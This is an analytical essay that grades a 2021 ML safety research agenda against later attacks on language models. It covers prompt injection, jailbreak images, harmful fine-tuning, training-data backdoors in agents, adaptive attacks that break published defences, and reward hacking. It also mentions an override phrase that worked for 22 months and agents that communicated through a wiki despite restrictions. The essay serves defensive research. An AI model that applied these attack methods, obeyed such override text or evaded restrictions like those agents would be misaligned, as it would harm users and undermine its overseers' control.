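| Optimised jailbreak images | Covered by a principle | Touched on in passing | Covered by a principle | Covered by a principle |
| Pictures that carry a harmful meaning | Touched on in passing | Absent | Covered by a principle | Covered by a principle |
| Planted instructions | Touched on in passing | Touched on in passing | Covered by a principle | Touched on in passing |
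| Repeated sampling | Covered by a principle | Covered by a principle | Named | Absent |
| Decomposition | Touched on in passing | Touched on in passing | Absent | Absent |

Brundage and colleagues get their mark for decomposition because they stressed that harmless and harmful tasks often need the same abilities. A drone that delivers parcels, for example, is not very different from one that delivers explosives.

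The agenda is the only list with something on every row, but it has the best grade, or ties for it, on only two of the six. A reader who took the best idea from each list would have had at least a general principle for every row except decomposition. That comparison makes the lists look better than they were, because a long list will contain some successes by luck, and a reader in 2021 could not have known which entries to take seriously. Brundage and colleagues, for example, also wrote about drone swarms, forged videos and robots that assassinate ministers.

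### The 2022 versions

The agenda's last revision, in June 2022, did not describe any of the four attacks closely enough for it to count as "named". The early version already contained every remark behind the agenda's grades, including those on fine-tuning for hacking, careful prompting and limited queries.

Hendrycks and a co-author restated the agenda in 2022 for readers worried about existential risk, and this version comes slightly closer to foreseeing these attacks. It mentions users who might "intentionally misalign a model", which is a fair description of harmful fine-tuning. But the remark is in a list of things that an anomaly detector might catch, and a detector is little use when users run the model on their own computers. The post also warns that a malicious actor might hijack an aligned AI, but this warning is part of a discussion of weaknesses in conventional software.

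The restatement advises researchers to make minimal assumptions about adversaries and says that "attack budgets could be large". This could be a prediction of attacks with thousands of queries, or it could refer to the permitted size of a change to the input, which is what "budget" often means in work on adversarial examples. The post doesn't specify which. None of these additions would raise a grade.

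In June 2022, nobody had publicly demonstrated any of the four attacks on a language model, and the first known report of prompt injection, from the month before, was still private. It would therefore be unfair to call this a failure to catch up.

### How long the attacks took to arrive

The months in this table run from September 2021. The last column gives an early system on which somebody could have tried the attack.

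| Attack | First clear public demonstration | Months after the agenda | Early suitable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | 12 | GPT-3, open to selected developers from June 2020 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | 17 | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
| Optimised jailbreak images | June 2023 | 21 | MiniGPT-4, April 2023 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | October 2023 | 25 | Llama 2 Chat, July 2023 |
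| Decomposition across two models | June 2024 | 33 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Repeated sampling on a large scale | December 2024 | 39 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |

These dates are approximate because users often try things informally before anybody studies them. But indirect injection, jailbreak images and harmful fine-tuning all appeared within about three months of a suitable target becoming available. Researchers evidently had the methods already and lacked only a target, so forecasting these three attacks largely meant forecasting which products would be released.

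By contrast, a developer could have tried a direct injection such as Riley Goodside's translation trick before the agenda came out, because some developers had already had access to GPT-3 for 15 months.

### Which misses were avoidable?

**Planted instructions** were the easiest to foresee of the attacks the agenda missed. The agenda contains an assistant with a credit card, its bibliography contains a paper about hijacking assistants through television advertisements, and one of its authors had run related experiments. Combining these ideas did not require a new system. The best counterargument is that many other people failed to combine them too. Developers, some with a strong interest in security, had been building products on GPT-3 since 2020, and the first known report came almost two years later. Models also had to become better at following instructions before planted ones were much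 of a threat. These are good reasons not to blame the four authors in particular, but they do not show that the attack was unforeseeable, since a single research direction on voice assistants would have pointed readers towards it.

Researchers in 2021 could have studied the general question behind **harmful fine-tuning**, though not the attack itself. For example, they could have taken the GPT-3 that OpenAI had improved with 80 texts and tested whether the improvement survived further training. One objection is that the safeguards people later stripped did not exist yet, so it would have seemed odd to ask academics to protect them. That seems mostly right, but it is a weaker answer to the broader complaint that the agenda covered how to remove a dangerous capability but not whether someone could put it back.

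The agenda largely foresaw optimised jailbreak images but missed pictures with a harmful meaning. The case of an apple that a system misclassified because it was labelled "iPod" should have been enough to suggest them. One can reply that misclassifying an object is a different problem from failing to refuse a request that the system has interpreted correctly. The omission has also mattered little, since such pictures rarely appear in known attacks.

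The agenda already included the number of queries, which is the right variable for **repeated sampling**. One more sentence could have covered the effect of randomness, since the evidence was in the Codex paper, which the agenda cited. The omission is understandable, because the Codex result was about ability, and nobody thinks of a refusal as a matter of chance until there are models that refuse. But the same arithmetic already applied to guessing passwords, where more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

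**Decomposition** is the most excusable omission. The principle was more than 40 years old, and the agenda could have mentioned it. But the attack is only worth the trouble if a model can do the difficult part of a task, and the models of 2021 rarely could. Codex failed at more than two thirds of fairly short programming exercises on its first attempt. A researcher who thought of the two-model attack that autumn would probably have tried it, got poor results and moved on.

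## What in the agenda held up?

Judging the agenda only by four attacks that became prominent later is a little unfair, because this leaves out other threats that it described well, and most of its advice on defence.

### Poisoned training data

Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that someone who posted "a few carefully crafted" images, pieces of code or sentences online could plant a backdoor in models that later trained on them. The warning earns the grade "named" because a reader could have set up an experiment directly from it. It partly reported existing research, including a 2021 paper that Carlini co-wrote. The claim that "a few" would be enough was doubtful, because large language models train on so much text that a small number of bad documents might seem too diluted to matter.

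Earlier experiments on language models had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters typically needs about 260 billion tokens of text. To control 0.1% of that, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the later tests, which few attackers could do.

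Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and Carlini was a senior adviser. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

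The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but attacking them did not take more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

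Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and Anthropic warns in its summary of the study that the result may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Two studies from 2026 did test this, and they found opposite trends as model size increased. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands into a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur in a user's file names, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%.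 In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead taught models to favour one company over a competitor. After clean training, their smallest model kept about 40% of this bias and the largest ones kept less than 15%.

The behaviours differ enough that both results may be right. Clean training might gradually shift a general preference, but it has little chance to correct a response to a trigger that never appears in it. Hu and colleagues also used roughly half a million poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, their attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. A few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model of moderate size, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably take over an agent.

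An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for text posted in public comment sections. They detected comments on 3.4% of web pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to select training data. The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

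At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. The researchers thought an attacker could do this with automated posting, though they simulated the posting and did not post to live websites.

The agenda's warning seems to have held up better than its proposed remedies. It proposed tools to detect poisoned data and backdoored models. But Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned data read like ordinary technical writing, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tests. They considered it more practical to check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

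### Scores that another model can exploit

The agenda also warned about proxy gaming, in which a system exploits errors in the model that scores its behaviour. It recommended regularly testing these scoring models, called learned reward functions, for loopholes. One example was a program in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

Proxy gaming, also called reward hacking, affected later research on attacks too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write attacks, using scores as the reward. They found that automated graders were vulnerable to both adversarial examples and reward hacking, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

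This evidence is weaker than the evidence for poisoning, because the graders were used to measure attacks in an experiment, not to train a commercial assistant. But it closely fits the agenda's description, and the agenda was right to treat a learned score as another model to defend.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The agenda's advice to prepare for attacks of unknown form applied to language models too, but researchers often neglected it. According to Nasr and colleagues, most papers tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or on general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. The team chose 12 published defences and designed attacks for each. Their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack.

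| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

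In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Meta-SecAlign had also reduced hijacking considerably in INFUSE, which used attacks prepared in advance. These results are compatible, because a defence can stop most existing attacks and still fail against one designed to beat it.

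People did even better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios. An automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

The tests favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets and, in automated attacks on filters, could use the filter's confidence score to improve the next attempt. The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, not the resources this would take, so the success rates do not predict how often criminals would succeed. But the results show that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it. In the researchers' view, a test can show at most that a serious attempt to break a defence failed.

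### Why adversarial training and certification lost their footing

Adversarial training, which the agenda recommended, has mostly been applied to language models in a weaker form. The version that worked best for images involves searching for a new worst-case input at every step of training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were instead trained on attacks that their developers had generated with rules of thumb and automated methods. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on fixed or weak attacks had already failed for images, and that the stronger version protects only against the kinds of attack included in the search. The stronger version also requires a fast and reliable program for finding attacks, but people still often outperform such programs on text.

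Certification has done worse. In their February 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, see little hope of defending language models with methods based on formal principles. Certificates for image classifiers rely on a limit, ε, on how far a picture can be altered, which is small enough that the answer should stay the same.

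A chat assistant has to meet a different requirement: no input should produce a harmful answer. There is no original input to measure distance from, so there is no natural choice of ε. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so it is unclear what a proof would have to show. If the attacker can also change the weights, the requirement has to hold for every altered version of the model that is still useful.

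Rando and colleagues give a reason earlier researchers did not worry about attackers who change a model's weights. Someone who could retrain an image classifier could make it inaccurate, which is a trivial attack. Someone who retrains a language model wants to remove its refusals but keep its knowledge. The earlier focus on classifiers may partly explain why the agenda's robustness section considered only inputs.

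The paper argues that these problems have also become harder to solve and to evaluate. Gradients are a poor guide to changing text, so defenders can't automatically search for the worst case. To test a defence against fine-tuning, they have to search the model's weights, which often involves a thousand times as many numbers as searching inputs. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but an attack may fool the judge too. A defence that uses the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score, whether or not it was safe. Companies also update closed models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce.

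Even the simplified problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Rando and colleagues therefore warn that another decade of research might not achieve much.

They also discuss several reasons this could be too gloomy. The problems may look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, as the agenda had urged. Jailbreaks may also be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while an image classifier has to label each picture correctly. They reply that decomposition attacks make even the goal of avoiding certain answers hard to define.

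Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but most models still fail against some attacks, and rare failures become more serious as models become more capable. A final objection is that companies may not need guarantees if several safeguards together make failure unlikely. Rando and colleagues agree that such safeguards protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

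They suggest separating studies of real security problems from basic science, and using small, well-defined problems for the science. This is compatible with the agenda's advice to rely less on norm-bounded attacks, because that advice did not reject simplified problems as such.

### From anomaly detectors to classifiers

Later evidence bears most directly on the argument that safeguards can be good enough without a guarantee. The agenda recommended anomaly detectors, but some companies now protect chat assistants with classifiers that look for particular kinds of harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Its developers trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

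The agenda proposed anomaly detectors, which are meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, whereas these classifiers are trained in advance on forbidden subjects. But the agenda was right to stress false alarms. The first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its earlier classifier. Attackers had spread a request across harmless-looking text, or had the model disguise its answers, some of which made sense only alongside the question. The new classifier therefore reads the question and answer together. A cheaper check screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier.

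In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the main model has already calculated. If ψ is the list of these numbers at some point in the answer, and *w* and *b* are values learned in training, the estimated probability of harm is

1 / (1 + e^−(w · ψ + b)).

For one open model, the researchers' figures imply that a probe needs only about one 20,000th of the computation of a small separate classifier.

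To test the systems, Anthropic offered rewards to people who found a single method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
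| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then full classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row is a later version of the 2025 design, adjusted to refuse less. The cost savings are large and convincing, but the security improvement is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no more secure than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming independent attempts, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

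No participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions, for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the earlier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result for the final system is encouraging, but participants could have missed universal jailbreaks there too.

### Layers with holes

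The agenda ends with a Swiss cheese model, a standard picture in safety engineering. Each slice is an imperfect protection, and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The agenda's slices were research areas, such as robustness and monitoring, but the same reasoning applies to filters stacked in a product. A second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses.

The Anthropic tests give this some support. The probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely about which exchanges were harmful than two separate classifiers did, and combining them blocked more attacks than either did alone. But an adaptive attacker can look for an input that gets past every layer at once, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several safeguards combined.

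The AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. In the meantime, companies had added better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repairs. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, but a fortyfold increase is substantial, and the institute expects that a novice would need much longer.

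Progress elsewhere was uneven. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were usually weaker for subjects other than biology. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so the effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter more. Open-weight models gained the least, because anyone who runs one can switch off the extra layers of defence.

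The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still useful because they delay when dangerous abilities become widely available. Society can use that time to prepare. For hacking, the delay may be short, since open models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

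## What do the misses show about forecasting threats?

The agenda's gaps have at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. The products that people later attacked may not have existed in 2021. Attackers' goals may have changed, from making a system err to unlocking abilities that its developer had tried to restrict. Researchers may have focused too much on image classifiers. Or the agenda may have relied on assumptions about attackers' limits that did not hold.

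### Which explanation fits which attack?

A good explanation of the misses should not also predict a miss where the agenda did well. Optimised jailbreak images are a useful test of this, because the agenda's general advice led almost directly to them.

| Attack | No target in 2021 | Attackers' goal changed | Attention on image classifiers | Limits on attackers that did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
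| Harmful fine-tuning | Fits well | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits partly |
| Optimised jailbreak images (largely foreseen) | True, but caused no miss | True, but caused no miss | Helped | Does not fit |
| Pictures that carry a harmful meaning | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits partly | Does not fit |
| Planted instructions | Fits poorly | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits partly |
| Repeated sampling | Fits partly | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits partly |
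| Decomposition | Fits well | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits partly |

The lack of a system to attack is a good explanation for why the 2021 agenda missed decomposition attacks. It is a poor explanation for missing planted instructions, because researchers could have tried those on voice assistants. The agenda also covered optimised jailbreak images even though there was no system to attack with them.

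People also tend to underestimate how soon AI systems will become more capable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on other subjects, predicted how language models would score on benchmarks. On three of these benchmarks, the experts had given the results that models later achieved probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. People who don't expect models to become this capable will probably not worry much about attacks that depend on that capability.

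The change in attackers' goals explains more of the misses. An attacker gains very little by retraining a classifier but can unlock something valuable by retraining a chat model, and decomposition can work without the model making a mistake. The explanation is weaker for planted instructions, where the attacker mainly wants to use the victim's authority.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* noted that prompts might draw out harmful content, but it discussed this in one section and attackers in another. Connecting the two passages would have led to the idea of jailbreaks, in which attackers write prompts to draw out such content.

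The separation between safety and security research predates the 2021 agenda. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe two communities that developed somewhat separately, with safety researchers mostly studying accidents and security researchers studying attackers. They note that the agenda treated many security problems as part of safety, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had concentrated on accidents. The agenda was therefore an improvement in this respect, though it didn't fully connect the two subjects.

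The agenda's focus on image classifiers best explains why it missed planted instructions and the randomness behind repeated sampling. A classifier usually has one input, supplied by one person, and gives the same answer to it every time. Some habits from research on classifiers carried over into research on language models. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that research on language model security "needs better threat models". According to the talk, people can write attacks on language models without advanced methods, yet studies of optimised attacks took up a disproportionate share of the literature. Researchers had mostly ignored attackers who work through a conversation over several turns, who are very common. The talk also criticised early work on hijacking agents for misspecified threat models, but credited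 newer benchmarks with better ones.

The weakest of the four explanations for the misses is that the agenda assumed false limits on attackers. It advised researchers to drop the most common limit, on how much an attacker could change an image. It did include attackers who could read a model's weights but not retrain it, and its hopeful case for private models assumed few queries. But neither assumption explains a miss as well as the change in goals or the focus on classifiers does.

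### The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the agenda's four authors, also tried a more exact way of looking ahead. In August 2021, a month before the agenda came out, his research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions as well as single numbers. The first results came in a year later:

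| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures altered by an attacker | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them. Progress was slower than they expected only on the robustness benchmark, where there may have been none. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against altered images, lists a model from March 2021 that scored 66.56%, so the record had apparently not improved since before the contest opened. The first model above 70.4% came from a 2023 paper. In April 2026, a model from 2024 still led with 73.71%.

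The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. The website also limited how wide a distribution they could enter, so some of their ranges were probably too narrow. However, Steinhardt separately paid a group of experienced forecasters who didn't have that limit, and they also underestimated progress on MATH.

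Steinhardt found the slow progress on robustness somewhat worrying because it suggested that abilities were improving quickly while safety was not. That is a lot to conclude from one benchmark, CIFAR-10, whose score covers only norm-bounded changes. A month later, the agenda advised researchers to rely less on this simplification.

Between August 2021 and June 2023, people publicly demonstrated direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and optimised jailbreak images. None of these attacks could have changed the CIFAR-10 score, so a forecaster could have predicted that score perfectly every year without foreseeing any of them.

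Steinhardt could hardly have avoided this. A forecasting question needs clear rules for deciding the answer, and writing those rules requires describing the event in advance. Nobody could have set a question about web pages that hijack chat assistants without first thinking of the attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors drew nearly the same distinction in the agenda's section on decision-making. They wrote that forecasting can refine estimates of "well-defined risks", and proposed separate AI tools to help "unearth new sources of risk".

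A broader measure, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers, would have reflected changes in company policy as well as in security. *How (not) to hack AI?* points out that companies have moved away from judgmental refusals, so older benchmarks may count an answer as a successful attack when current policies would allow it.

Forecasting a fixed measure seems to improve with practice. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own predictions for MATH and MMLU, though he did not return to the robustness question. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, well within the range he had expected. He had still forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, an important cause of progress, and one lesson he drew was to leave room for "other" causes.

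That lesson is harder to apply to attacks, because a defender who expects "some other attack" still doesn't know what to build. Someone forecasting a benchmark score can allow for unknown causes of progress by widening the distribution, since any of them would raise the same score.

### The case for responding quickly

Several of these attacks appeared within months of the products they targeted. If attacks usually follow products, developers might do better to respond quickly than to try to predict them. A developer who waits can study real attacks and avoid spending years on imaginary ones. Faster repairs, for example, probably helped raise the time experts need for a universal jailbreak from minutes to hours.

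Qi and Huang offer another argument for this view. Accidents happen at fairly stable rates, so past data help predict them, but attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. An error that would occur by accident once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to future attacks, and they say that security work tends to prepare for the worst case instead.

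But a developer can respond quickly only if it can still change the system. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people already had copies. Stripped models are probably the most important of the four threats, and developers can do the least about them after release.

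Repairs can also be too narrow. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) compare safety training to an arms race in which developers patch each jailbreak while similar ones keep working. They report that a simple phrase telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. New attacks are much easier to develop than new defences, so a defender who only reacts to attacks will usually be behind.

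Hendrycks and his co-authors argued for starting early by citing a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The figure comes from aircraft and may not apply to AI, but the case for starting early is reasonable. For jailbreaks of a closed model, responding quickly seems more useful than foresight. Foresight is more useful for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights or building an agent that reads instructions and outside text as one sequence.

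### What older security problems suggest

Williams-King and colleagues think the history of computer security can provide some of this foresight. Their closest comparison is with memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to change values in a computer's memory. In older programming languages such as C, a program can write past the end of a list and overwrite whatever comes next. If the attacker can get the computer to treat the data it wrote there as instructions, they may gain control of the whole machine.

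Programmers have spent decades patching such bugs, which still make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Using languages that prevent the error was the more lasting remedy. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot win an arms race where code and data have no clear boundary, so they should change the environment. This conclusion supports enforcing rules outside the model to defend against prompt injection.

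They also predicted that attackers would keep winning until somebody created more principled defences, and that it would be difficult to keep control of a model over the long run and to specify its rewards correctly. The adaptive attacks that later broke 12 published defences support the prediction about attackers. However, that prediction is hard to disprove, because any defence that held could be called principled. The comparison also came more than two years after the first public reports of prompt injection. Computer security has many old problems, and it is much easier to choose the relevant one afterwards.

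### Asking who can write to each channel

A more systematic method is to list every channel through which something can enter or change a system, and ask who can write to each one. Its supporters can argue that it requires no guesses about future products and no special imagination. They can also point out that weights, inputs, retrieved content and the number of queries correspond closely to the four attacks.

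That match is suspicious, since anyone who picks those four channels today already knows the answers. A fairer trial uses only channels that appear in the 2021 agenda or follow directly from its examples:

| Channel | Where it appears in the agenda | Who could write to it | What the question suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Attackers who insert backdoors directly, and models fine-tuned for hacking | Anyone with a copy, or a customer who can retrain the model | Retraining that undoes a developer's work |
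| Training data | Poisoned images, code and sentences online | Anyone who posts in public | Backdoors |
| User's input | Careful prompts that produce harmful content | Every user | Jailbreaks |
| Sensors | Cars with several cameras | Anyone near the road | Altered signs that fool all the cameras |
| Content read during a task | An assistant that books flights | Airlines, advertisers and website owners | Planted instructions |
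| Number of queries | Defences against limited-query attacks | Anyone who can open accounts | Repeated attempts from many accounts |
| Scores for a model's behaviour | Learned reward functions and human approval | Raters, users and other models | Dishonest ratings that teach bad behaviour |
| Alarms for human monitors | Anomaly detectors and alarm fatigue | Anyone who can trigger an alarm | False alarms that hide a real attack |

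The exercise works well for planted instructions, the most avoidable of the misses. The agenda does not mention what the booking assistant reads, but the assistant has to read a list of flights to book one, and a stranger writes that list. Asking who can write to that list leads almost immediately to the attack.

The list of channels works less well for harmful fine-tuning. The weights row leads to an attacker who retrains a model, but a researcher would also have to ask what the attacker would gain to see why the attack is worthwhile. That again depends on the change in goals, which the list does not include. The list misses decomposition entirely, because each request is something an honest user might write. To find it, a researcher would also have to ask where the answers go and what somebody could combine them with.

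The larger problem is that the method also produces many threats that have not mattered. Altered road signs, dishonest ratings and floods of false alarms are plausible, but none was used in the criminal and spying campaigns described earlier. A complete exercise would produce many more, because eight channels, five kinds of people who might write to each and four possible goals make 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 combinations to consider.

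One could rank these attacks by how many people can write to the channel, how easily they can do it and what they would gain. Planted instructions would rank high on all three, since anyone can put up a web page and the reward is control of somebody else's assistant. Backdooring a face recognition system to admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery would rank lower, because the attacker needs access to the system's training and has to be there in person.

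But people often learn the cost of an attack only by trying it. Before 2023, few would have guessed how cheaply fine-tuning could remove a commercial model's refusals. The exercise therefore seems most useful for choosing cheap experiments. It would have exposed most of the agenda's gaps, but not which ones to take most seriously.

### Should anyone score an agenda as a forecast?

A research agenda has to persuade people to work on problems. The most likely threat is not always the best problem to suggest, because others may already be working on it or the systems needed to study it may not exist yet. A successful agenda may also make its warnings look wrong, because researchers fix the problems before attackers exploit them. If readers credit an agenda for every later attack it happened to mention, authors will write long, vague lists.

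These are good objections to a simple count of hits and misses, but the agenda is still open to criticism because it made claims about the future. It focused on problems where greater capabilities could be expected to reduce safety, or which were otherwise "poised to become more challenging in this decade", and it proposed research directions for the next few years. A reader can reasonably ask whether those expectations were right, and whether the advice depended on a mistaken picture of the attacker.

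### Do later lists predict or record?

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) drew up a much longer agenda of 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. They named the 2021 agenda among earlier works that did not discuss many of the new problems language models present. Their own list includes jailbreaks, prompt injection and the failure of fine-tuning to assure safety. They also state, in a heading, that a language model's input has no robust levels of privilege, which accurately explains why planted instructions work.

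Anwar and colleagues were mostly recording what others had found on those subjects. Their agenda came out in April 2024, after the public demonstrations of indirect injection, jailbreak images and harmful fine-tuning. They also deliberately prioritized challenges that were "not speculative". This makes the agenda a reliable guide for new researchers, but it tends to leave out threats nobody has demonstrated yet.

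Some parts of the agenda do look ahead. It includes the question of whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned training data, on which two studies in 2026 found opposite trends. Raising a question can direct researchers to the right variable even if it doesn't predict the result. Another challenge in the agenda is that testing agents one at a time does not ensure that a group of them is safe. This challenge, which includes collusion between agents, looked more urgent in 2026, after some of OpenAI's agents had communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions. It also comes close to covering decomposition across two models, which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated two months after the agenda appeared. However, its topics concern how agents affect one another, while Jones and colleagues studied a person who combines separate models.

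Casper and colleagues' 2026 paper, which Hendrycks co-wrote, is narrower and sets out 16 open problems for open-weight models. Tampering, which the 2021 agenda only touched on, is now one of the two defining difficulties, along with the uncontrolled spread of copies. The paper's first three groups of problems concern filtering training data, making models resist tampering and testing models after tampering.

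This too is largely a record of what had already happened, including some serious harm. Modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The paper contains one forecast that people can already check. Casper and colleagues cited estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and suggested that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. The journal version appeared in March 2026, and by autumn GLM-5.3 had nearly matched the hacking ability of a closed model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The forecast was right about the direction and probably about the timing, though "soon" and "critical" are vague. It also extended a known trend, which is much easier than thinking of a new kind of attack.

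More speculatively, Casper and colleagues ask whether a model could gain a dangerous ability from training documents that each passed a filter as harmless, since models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information. It is still unknown whether this happens in practical settings. If it proves to be a serious weakness, they will deserve more credit for asking about it than for describing fine-tuning.

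### What would count as a fair test?

A fair test would score a list only on attacks that nobody had publicly demonstrated when the list came out. For the list by Anwar and colleagues, this excludes indirect injection but leaves large-scale repeated sampling, which Hughes and colleagues demonstrated in December 2024. Somebody who has not read the list should choose the later attacks that mattered, because someone who has will tend to choose attacks that match it. Each entry should also be specific enough for a reader to set up an experiment.

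The test also has to penalise long lists. Suppose six new attacks turn out to matter. A list of all 160 combinations from the channel exercise might include five of them, while a careful list of ten threats includes three. The long list has better coverage, 83% against 50%. But a funder who can afford ten projects and picks them at random from the long list will study only about 0.3 important attacks on average (10 × 5/160). With the short list, the same funder would study three.

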